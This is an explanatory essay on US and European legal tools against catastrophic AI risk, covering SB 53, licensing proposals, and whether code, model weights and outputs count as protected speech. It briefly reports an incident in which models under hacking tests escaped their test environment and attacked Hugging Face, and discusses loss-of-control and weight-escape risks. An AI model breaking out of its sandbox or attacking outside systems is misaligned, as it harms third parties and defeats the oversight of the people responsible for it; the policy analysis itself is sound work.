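# Legal tools against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and how far free-speech law limits them

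## What these instruments regulate, and how they differ from content rules

Governments can use several legal tools to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on a very large scale. They can require a company to get approval before it trains or releases a powerful model, order it to stop offering one, make it test for dangerous abilities, restrict sales of the chips on which models run, demand disclosures and accident reports, and make companies pay for damage. Regulators have used most of these tools for decades on drugs, banks and power plants. But AI's output is largely language, images and computer code, which free-speech law protects when people produce them. In the United States, a rule about what a model may say would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It therefore matters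 whether a government can reduce the danger without regulating what models say.

### What counts as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large economic damage from one event or chain of events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage (full text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, set its threshold at mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Legislators chose these thresholds, and no scientific boundary underlies them. An accident that kills forty people falls below the SB 53 threshold, and so do thousands of separate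 frauds that together cost more than a billion dollars.

Under SB 53, the harm must also result from the model giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

The evidence for these routes is more direct for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is weaker evidence than demonstrating one, though the companies thought it enough to act on. For cyberattacks, companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated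 groups use AI tools, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists among documented concerns that models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. The SB 53 definition appears to miss part of this risk, because a billion-dollar attack in which a gang closely supervised the model would not meet the "no meaningful human oversight" condition.

Loss of control means that a model acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real-world case of its kind. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth adds that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been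 much worse. Both human attackers and uncontrolled models could reach such infrastructure, and its failure is one of the more plausible ways for a software incident to kill people.

### Models, weights and release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so SB 53 instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture can run the model on suitable hardware, so a thief who copies the weights has in effect stolen the model.

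In a closed release, the company keeps the model's weights on servers it controls and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. In an open release, it publishes the weights for download and gives up most of that control. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that developers of open models often cannot monitor use, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. A later order to withdraw such a model would bind the company but would not remove copies already downloaded. Ball nevertheless judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their added risks, but allowed that this could change.

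A company can also use a model internally, for its own research or engineering, before release or without ever releasing it. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment and the statute covers it through separate duties. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July incident mainly to a research model that the company had kept for internal use. A rule that applied only from release would not have covered that model.

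### Content rules and other rules

Whether a content rule applies depends on the ideas, information or viewpoint that an output expresses. Other rules depend on what a model can do, how a company behaves, what hardware it buys or what harm results. As a rough test, a rule is not a content rule if an official could apply it without reading anything the model had written. Courts do not use this test, but it tracks a distinction that has mattered to them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that courts in earlier software cases sided with the government because they accepted its interest in regulating how the software functioned, even where they disagreed on whether software was speech. The paper still advises policymakers to assume that AI models will receive a high level of First Amendment protection.

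A ban on political falsehoods in model outputs is a content rule by any definition, because to enforce it an official must read the output and decide that it concerns politics and is false. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its documented harms. Such a ban would also do very little to prevent mass casualties.

A duty to secure weights against theft is at the other extreme. An inspector would check access controls, encryption and staff vetting in the same way whatever the model's output, and even if it had never produced any. SB 53 imposes this duty indirectly, by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights, and then to comply with it. Only the publication requirement involves the company's own speech.

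A duty to report a breach is triggered by an event and likewise restricts no output. But it does force a company to speak, which raises a separate constitutional question about compelled speech. A rule that avoids the content problem may also still not work. Under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

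A ban on releasing a model that gives working help with a biological weapon is much harder to classify. California's legislature passed a similar ban in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Such a ban can be described as a rule on capability, because it depends on a measured ability and applies to the model as a whole rather than to any sentence, regardless of the model's opinions. But that ability is largely an ability to convey information. Evaluators find out whether the help works by examining the model's answers, and the harm occurs only if a person reads an answer, understands it and acts on it.

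SB 53 raises a similar difficulty. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model. The exemption is sensible, since a model that repeats a textbook adds little danger. But applying it requires someone to compare the model's output with what is available in libraries and on websites, which is a judgement about information. The difficulty would shrink if the model did the work itself, for instance by operating laboratory equipment, because the rule would then look more like one on conduct. But Bengio and colleagues describe a worry about help to novices, and much of that help is advice. Whether the rule is treated as one on conduct or on speech depends on how courts treat code and model outputs under the First Amendment.

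### Where each instrument acts

A hypothetical company orders a large number of AI chips, trains a model on them for several months, tests it, uses it in its own research and then sells access to the public. Six months later, the model plays a part in an attack that shuts down a network of hospitals. The table follows the model from the chip order to the attack.

| Point in the model's life | Instrument | Trigger | Duty-holder | State action | Before or after harm |
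|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchase | Controls on computing power | Sale or export of advanced chips, or access to a large cluster | Chip seller, exporter or data-centre operator | Grants or refuses permission | Before |
| Training or release | Licensing | A plan to train or release a model above a set size or capability | Developer | Approves, refuses or attaches conditions | Before |
| Training onward | Weight security | Possession of the weights | Developer | Sets standards, inspects, fines | Before |
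| Testing | Mandatory testing | Completion of a model or of a stage of training | Developer, often with an outside evaluator | Sets the tests or reviews the results | Before |
| Internal use | Reports on internal risk | Use of the model inside the company | Large developer | Receives confidential summaries | Before |
| Release | Public safety disclosures | Release of a new or substantially changed model | Developer | Checks publication, penalises false statements | Before |
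| After release, or during internal use | Withdrawal order | An official finding that the model is too dangerous to keep running | Developer and any company that hosts the model | Orders the company to stop offering or running it | Either |
| Accident | Incident report | A harmful or dangerous event that the law defines | Developer | Reviews the report, alerts other agencies | After the event, perhaps in time to prevent another |
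| Accident | Liability | Injury or loss that a claimant can trace to the model | Developer, sometimes the user | Courts award damages or penalties | After, though the prospect of paying may change conduct earlier |

Some rows describe law in force and others describe proposals. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The law does not require developers to be licensed or give anyone the power to order a shutdown. The Governor of California announced recommendations in November 2026 that would go further (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are independent testing through every stage of training, development and deployment, authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and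 power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would still have to enact them.

The earlier an instrument acts, the more it rests on prediction. An official who refuses a training licence has no accident to point to and no model to examine, because training has not begun. A court that awards damages knows what the harm was but can no longer prevent it. Among early measures, requiring approval before release carries the greatest constitutional risk. If a court regarded release as speech, it could treat the requirement as a prior restraint, a bar on speech before anyone makes it, which American courts view with particular suspicion. Refusing to sell chips is further removed from anything a model might express.

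### Models, developers and uses

Legislators must also choose what triggers a rule. The trigger may be a model with certain properties, a certain kind of company, or a particular use of AI.

SB 1047 was model-based, with training compute as its main trigger. This approach places the burden on a few developers and leaves users alone, but technical properties go out of date quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month the bill was vetoed. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A legislature could instead use a dangerous property as the trigger, such as a tendency to deceive, but then developers would have a reason not to look for it.

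Use-based rules apply when someone puts an AI system to use. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a firm might have needed an assessment just to post a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. For catastrophic risk, the more serious objection to use-based rules is that some dangers arise in training, where users can neither detect nor correct them. Use-based rules can also come close to content rules, since many uses of a language model are communication.

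Ball and Ramakrishnan favour entity-based regulation, which applies to companies with certain characteristics, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare AI developers with banks, which American law regulates largely as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs already on the market rarely change in that way, so the law can regulate them product by product. Rules on the whole company can cover an employee who sabotages safety systems, the theft of a valuable training method, or a capable model that lacks dangerous biological data working alongside a weaker one that has it.

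The case is good as long as only big spenders pose the danger, but Ball's own figures suggest that this may change. He expected a capability that is expensive today to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, which would put it within reach of companies far below any billion-dollar threshold. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be necessary.

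SB 53 mixes the approaches. A compute threshold determines which models and developers it covers, but the heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that roughly five to eight companies met that test. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier-AI laws that also centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

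## When code, model weights and AI outputs count as speech

A developer challenging a ban on releasing a dangerous model would probably begin by arguing that the ban restricts speech. American courts would first ask whether the First Amendment covers the regulated thing, be it source code, a file of weights or a chatbot's answers. If it does, they would then ask whether the law targets what the speech communicates, and the answer largely decides which test the law has to pass. A law can restrict covered speech and still be upheld. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that software for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on distributing it.

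### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech because of its content. They presume such a law is unconstitutional unless the government proves that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law is content-based on its face if it applies only to certain topics or messages. A neutrally worded law also counts as content-based if legislators passed it because they disliked a message, or if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people said.

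Intermediate scrutiny goes back to *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under a law against destroying the cards. The government needed the cards to run the draft, whatever a person meant by burning one. Under the O'Brien test, a law that restricts expression only incidentally survives if it furthers an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restricts expression no more than that interest requires.

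The Court applied a similar test in its 1994 and 1997 decisions in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, which concerned a law requiring cable companies to carry local television stations. It upheld the law in 1997. *Turner* matters for catastrophic risk because it addresses how courts should treat predicted harms. The government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", a requirement that *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) quotes in discussing AI. But courts must also defer substantially to Congress's forecasts, since legislators often have to act before the evidence is complete. The defense of a law meant to prevent a first AI-assisted pandemic would depend heavily on that deference, and it is less clear that courts would defer as much to a state legislature.

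In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a national-security law that barred companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control. The government argued that China could collect data on 170 million American users and secretly manipulate what they saw. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It held that the law was content-neutral as applied to TikTok, because the concern about data had nothing to do with what anyone posted, and it therefore applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted the inference that China might exploit the data without requiring proof that China had done so, and it did not require Congress to choose the least restrictive remedy. The Court avoided ruling on the manipulation rationale by finding that Congress would have passed the law because of the data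 concern alone.

The decision is a weak precedent for AI law. The Court decided the case about a month after taking it, called its holding inherently narrow and warned that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. Justice Sotomayor thought the First Amendment plainly applied. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but would have upheld it anyway. The appeals court had assumed strict scrutiny applied and had also upheld the law, so a law can survive the stricter test when the security evidence is good.

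The Supreme Court's observation that TikTok could not "avoid or mitigate" the law by changing its speech does carry over to a rule that a company must protect its weights from thieves. But a company barred from releasing a model that gives weapons advice could comply by training the model to refuse, which changes the model's output. The Court also counted laws that regulate speech by its function or purpose as content-based. Its example was the ban on material support for terrorist groups, which it had upheld in 2010 even where the support consisted of training and advice. So if a model's answers are speech, a rule against weapons advice might well face strict scrutiny, and would have a fair chance of surviving it.

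### Code that both expresses and functions

It is harder to say whether the answers, or the software behind them, are speech. The closest precedents concern computer code and come from federal appeals courts, called circuits, whose rulings bind only the lower courts in their own regions.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required permission to publish it, and the State Department refused permission for the source code and for an academic paper describing the algorithm. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in 1999. Source code is program text that people can read, and a computer cannot run it until another program compiles it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. The panel found that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely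 and let colleagues check them, much as economists use graphs. It therefore held that encryption source code, as cryptographers used it, was expressive, even though anyone could compile it into a working program. The panel treated the permission requirement as a prior restraint, but it expressed no opinion on object code because the record contained nothing about expressive uses of it.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, so the opinion binds no court. The rehearing never took place. Atkinson and his co-authors say a change in the government's encryption rules made the case moot, while Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes a settlement that let Bernstein post his work. The opinion has nevertheless long served as the source of the slogan "code is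 speech", which goes well beyond what the original panel held.

The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a challenge to the same rules by a professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. It held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. The court did not ask how Junger's code was used. It considered what the code could do only when choosing the test, intermediate scrutiny, and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules passed. The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected that everything conveys information about itself, and that a padlock is not speech even though handing one over may be the best way to explain it.

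*Corley* concerned a ban on trafficking in tools that defeat copy protection. The Second Circuit said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected, while what a program conveys to its user may be. It presumed that the First Amendment covers code, including object code, when one programmer uses it to communicate with another. It still upheld the ban under intermediate scrutiny, because the law applied to the program for its ability to unlock DVDs, not for anything it conveyed to other programmers.

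That sorting may be useful for AI systems that act on their own. When a model breaks into a hospital network, most of its output is commands to other machines. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, those commands are not speech, even if a human briefly approves a step along the way. A rule against autonomous cyberattacks is therefore easier to defend than a rule against weapons advice, which is addressed to people.

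The newest appellate ruling is less favorable to developers. New Jersey made it a crime to distribute files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a licensed manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Judge Krause (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever invokes it must show that the particular use the law burdens communicates ideas. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment, so a law restricting it does not have to pass even intermediate scrutiny. Krause rejected the comparison with music because a score, unlike a program, cannot make anything happen just by being written. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain what its files expressed, and it had declined an invitation to add the missing facts.

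The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to take it up, arguing that the circuits now disagree on whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without further evidence that it is expressive. Under *Junger* a program's function affects how strictly a court reviews the law, but under the Third Circuit's rule a court can end the case because of that function before it reviews the law at all.

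### Model weights

Model weights do not fit neatly into any of these cases. Unlike source code, they are billions of numbers generated by an automatic training process, and even the engineers who ran it cannot read them as text.

Rozenshtein argues that code counts as speech only when people use it much as they use other forms of communication, so that its expressive role outweighs its function. In his view, people use weights to make a machine compute answers and do not exchange them to convey ideas, so weights belong with object code, outside the First Amendment. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, he, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield argued that no human writes the weights or can read them. Leading specialists had needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. Conduct is communicative when someone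 means to convey a particular message and viewers are likely to understand it, and weights seem to fail both tests.

Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, which would trigger the O'Brien test. A restriction on weights might also stop people from using a model, infringing their rights as a ban on selling a video game would. He thought this second exception mattered little because most people use models through the cloud. That argument is weaker than it was in 2024. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, reports that open-weight models are surging in popularity in the United States, and anyone who runs one needs the weights.

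*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) distinguishes a model's weights from the algorithms used to train and run it. It argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because people write them in readable languages such as Python, discuss them with colleagues and teach them in graduate courses, though the protection is perhaps weaker in a company than in a university. It argues that weights are not protected in this way, because they instruct a machine. If this is right, a law that stopped researchers from publishing a training method would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than one that stopped a company from publishing a finished model's weights.

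The comparison with object code doesn't fully support either argument. The *Bernstein* panel left open whether object code is speech, though Mark and Scher read the decision as saying it is not. The Second Circuit later presumed that object code is covered when programmers use it to communicate. The Third Circuit's approach better supports the argument against treating weights as speech, because that court considers the use that the law burdens, and most people download weights to run the model. A research group that publishes weights so that others can study how a model represents ideas would have a stronger claim, and might win.

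Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Mark and Scher. He regards algorithms as instructions, which courts usually review under the O'Brien test, but a language model's weights as data that encode a body of human speech selected by people. The Supreme Court has protected the editorial choices involved in compiling other people's speech, and he sees no reason for that protection to disappear when the compilation takes the form of weights. He also thinks it doesn't matter that people cannot read weights, since they cannot read the pits on a compact disc either. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, which suggests to him that weights carry a point of view.

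His argument is strongest against a law that dictates what goes into the training data. China's government audits training data for political reasons, and an American law that did the same would look like censorship whether or not weights are speech. The compact disc is a poor analogy, though, as Paradis partly concedes. A disc plays back one recording that somebody chose, while a model can produce countless texts that nobody chose, many of which contradict each other. His conclusion also seems too strong after *TikTok*, decided six months later, in which the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law that threatened to close an entire platform. A rule triggered by training compute likewise does not depend on what the weights express, even if they are speech.

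The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein in the 1990s, extended "code is speech" to AI models when it criticised the export controls that the government imposed on two Anthropic models in June 2026. It argues that people need software tools to exchange ideas, so cutting off the tools restricts expression. This argument does not depend on anyone being able to read the weights, but it concerns the people who use a model, so it hardly applies to weights that nobody is trying to run. EFF accepts that the cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation, provided that the rules are rational and even-handed.

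Vagle accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, and so recommends that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections from the start. This appears to be the most useful advice for a legislature. The protections would slow licensing somewhat, but a law built on the assumption that weights are not speech could be struck down if the Supreme Court decided that they are.

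### Outputs

A model's answers look far more like speech than its weights do. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that they are nevertheless not protected speech, because no one with First Amendment rights is communicating through them. He reaches this by elimination:

- The creator is not the speaker. A video game can tell its designer's story, but companies build language models to be able to say almost anything, including things that the engineers have never considered or would reject. They do not write the weights by hand and cannot reliably predict an answer. A child's words are not her parents' speech, and he thinks the same holds here.
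- The user is not the speaker either. People ask a model a question because they want something they did not already have in mind, and the reply is no more theirs than another person's reply would be.
- The model has no constitutional rights. Nor do most of the world's people, since the First Amendment does not protect foreigners outside the United States.
- A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. If none of them is speaking, the company has nothing to protect.

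He still sees limits on what the government may do, because Americans have an interest in hearing speech even when the speaker has no rights, and because they use AI as a tool to produce their own speech. Courts protect listening and the use of such tools, but under tests that are more lenient toward the government, including intermediate scrutiny.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take the other side in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that outputs can be the speech of the company that created the model and, according to Salib, they think this is true in many common cases. They put more weight on users' rights to receive information and to use AI in composing their own speech. Volokh has since pointed out that the Supreme Court protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda, and that readers benefit from the writings of dead authors. TechFreedom's *Why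 the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the right to receive information, and adds companies' right to editorial control.

Salib's claim about creators is more persuasive for some outputs than for others. Companies now work hard on how their models behave, and one that trains its model to avoid slurs or to treat political questions evenly is making something like an editorial choice. But such training also helps the government in the cases that matter for catastrophic risk, because a developer that trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents can hardly claim that an answer the model gives anyway is the developer's own message.

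The user's claim depends on how much they contributed to the output. Mark and Scher would protect text that a person intentionally creates with a model, even if the model distorts their meaning, because it is too similar to other forms of expression to exclude. They are less sure about systems that act well beyond the user's intentions. A user is still speaking when editing a speech with a chatbot, but is mainly listening when asking it how to culture a pathogen.

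Both sides accept that listeners have a right to receive AI outputs, but they disagree about how strong it is. Salib treats a restriction on listening as an indirect burden that calls for a lenient test. A court could just as well reason that a law keeping certain information from willing readers is content-based, and apply strict scrutiny no matter who or what produced the text. Atkinson and colleagues go further than Salib, arguing that a model has no intention to communicate, so its outputs are not speech and users have little or no right to receive them. They acknowledge that the law is unsettled.

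### A safety rule and a ban on criticism

Suppose one state bars the release of any model from which testers can easily get detailed instructions for a biological weapon, unless the developer adds effective safeguards. Suppose another state bars AI models from criticising the government.

The ban on criticism fails on almost every theory. If outputs are speech, the ban is a content rule that discriminates by viewpoint, and no compelling interest supports it. If outputs are only something to listen to or a tool, the ban still fails the O'Brien test, because its whole purpose is to suppress expression. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein say in Lawfare that courts would rightly strike down such a law. Rewriting it as a restriction on weights would not help, since the purpose would be the same. The position of Atkinson and colleagues gives the weakest grounds for challenging the ban, because it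 leaves users with so few rights to assert, and this seems a serious flaw in their view. Even under that position, the state might lose. As Krause reads *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court assumed that the data were a mere commodity and still struck down a ban on selling them to certain buyers, because the law discriminated by viewpoint.

The theories lead to different results for the safety rule. On the view in the Lawfare article, a court would apply intermediate scrutiny at most and uphold the rule, because preventing mass casualties is plainly an important interest and the rule reaches only models with the dangerous ability. Some good models might never be released, but the article compares this to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. It adds that the rule would no longer fit its purpose if officials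 rejected safety certifications without reading them or set standards that no one could ever meet.

If outputs are fully protected speech, the government's interest is still compelling, and the dispute is over whether the law is narrowly tailored. The developer would argue that the instructions are already in libraries, or that a narrower safeguard would work. Salib expects some carefully drawn rules to survive but thinks narrowing them would make them less effective. Courts have allowed governments to punish the spread of instructions for making illegal drugs or arranging a murder, and Paradis accepts that a law could stop AI systems from generating such instructions. Both sides would probably allow a narrow rule on weapons instructions, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They differ on laws about a model's size, development or distribution, which Paradis would subject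 to strict scrutiny even though an official could apply many of them without reading any outputs.

### Proportionality in Europe

Classification matters less in European human-rights law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that this protection covers the means of transmission as well as the content. A developer or user could therefore probably get a claim heard without first proving that model weights are like source code or a musical score.

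A government may still restrict the freedom if the restriction meets three conditions. A law must provide for it clearly enough for people to foresee its effect. It must pursue an aim that Article 10 lists, such as national security, public safety or the prevention of crime. And it must be "necessary in a democratic society", which the Court has read since *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976) to mean that it must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to its aim. The Court does not use fixed tiers of scrutiny. It allows governments some room for judgement, called the margin of appreciation, and narrows it sharply for political speech.

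The ban on criticising the government would fail quickly, because the Court protects political criticism most strongly. The rule on biological weapons would have a listed aim and address a serious need, so the dispute would be about evidence and alternatives. A state could fairly easily defend a ban on only those models that failed a published test, but if it banned all open weights, it would have to explain why the lighter rule was not enough.

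## Licensing before training or release

A licensing rule bars a company from training or releasing a model until a public authority approves it. American law normally lets a company sell a new product unless a rule forbids it. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing powerful frontier models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, but the federal government later turned against new AI rules. By December 2026, a Senate bill had proposed licensing again.

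### From application to renewal

Mark and Scher call such a regime approval regulation and apply it to training a model, releasing its weights, and selling access through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the company's servers. An agency that requires approval only for paid access can examine a finished model and correct a mistake later, but the company may already have used that model internally for months. Requiring approval is probably easiest to justify for weight release, because nobody can undo a release.

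A licensing law must first define who has to apply. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, does not require licenses, but it shows how a legislature might do this. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the bill's three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must file basic reports. Heavier duties begin at $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The top tier raises those thresholds to $5 billion and $10 billion and covers roughly five companies.

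A covered company would then file an application with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that the model will not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The company would break that claim into parts, for instance that the model refuses such requests, that the refusals hold up against people trying to get round them, and that monitoring catches most of the cases where the refusals fail. Each part needs evidence. Mark and Scher want developers to make this case before development begins, when there can be no test results. At that stage, the company could only commit to measuring certain things and to stopping if it got certain results.

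The agency reviews the file, runs or commissions its own tests, and then grants the license, refuses it or attaches conditions. It might allow paid access but not publication of the weights, or limit the model to customers whose identity the company has checked. A company can appeal a refusal, and must renew a license after a fixed period or a major change to the model. The law must also define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* points out, because from then on the government must follow a fair procedure before taking that interest away.

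### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Mark and Scher draw on three existing regimes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives a type certificate to an aircraft's design, including its component parts, and a production certificate to a factory that builds copies of it. An AI agency could likewise approve a model once and cover every copy running in every data center. It would have little need for production certificates, since copies of a file are identical. But an aircraft design stays much the same for years, whereas Ball reported in 2025 that companies were updating their models' weights almost weekly. He also noted research into models that keep learning, whose weights would change constantly. A certificate issued one month would therefore be weak evidence about the weights in use the next month.

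AI licensing could borrow the staged approval that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for drugs. The FDA follows a drug from laboratory work through progressively larger human trials to review, then monitors it on the market. An AI company could similarly get approval for internal use, then for a few hundred vetted customers, then for the public. Drug trials work because the volunteers resemble the patients who will later take the drug. But the people who matter most for catastrophic risk are a handful of attackers who choose their requests deliberately, and a trial on ordinary customers would reveal little about them.

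Nuclear licensing fits the danger of losing control better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires separate permits to build and run a reactor, along with features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher's AI equivalents of those features are air-gapping, which means keeping a system off outside networks, and defenses against the theft or escape of weights. A training permit could require both before the model existed. The comparison is weaker on evidence, because engineers know enough reactor physics to calculate many of the ways a plant can fail, while according to Ball, AI researchers do not fully understand how their systems work or how to control them. A reactor license can also run for forty years, which would be far too long for a model.

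Congress created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher use this history to argue that AI licensing should come before an accident, since a government might not recover from the worst AI accidents. An agency created that early would start without the kind of accident record that aviation regulators learned from. It would also face a constitutional question that doesn't arise when the FAA refuses to certify an aircraft.

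### The Senate talks and the bills that followed

In September 2026, Senators John Thune (the majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a bill that would have given the government a veto without requiring licenses. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill within a week.

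*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the bill's terms, as reported by Reuters. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

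By the end of the month the talks had stalled, as Cruz and Klobuchar both confirmed to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and the senators' proposal was not among them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to take over Congress in January, when Cruz would lose his chairmanship, so the proposal seems unlikely to survive in its September form.

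Of the three bills, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing regime, requiring approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would let the commerce secretary block models. It would also let the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, require companies to limit the growth of their models' capabilities, which comes close to requiring approval for training. The revised FRONTIER Act includes a blocking power but sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

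Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing harm above SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from the developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to order the block, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

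| Proposal | Release without approval? | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune talks | Yes, unless blocked | In dispute | The government, subject to challenge in federal court |
| MONITOR Act | No | Independent verification organizations | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Yes, if the model meets government standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary |
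| FRONTIER Act, revised | Yes, unless blocked | Independent verification organizations | The government |
| Anthropic draft | Yes, unless blocked | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A judge, at the department's request |

A licensing rule bars a company from releasing its model until officials approve it, whereas a blocking power lets the company release the model unless officials intervene. An understaffed agency would therefore delay harmless models under a licensing rule and let dangerous ones through under a blocking power.

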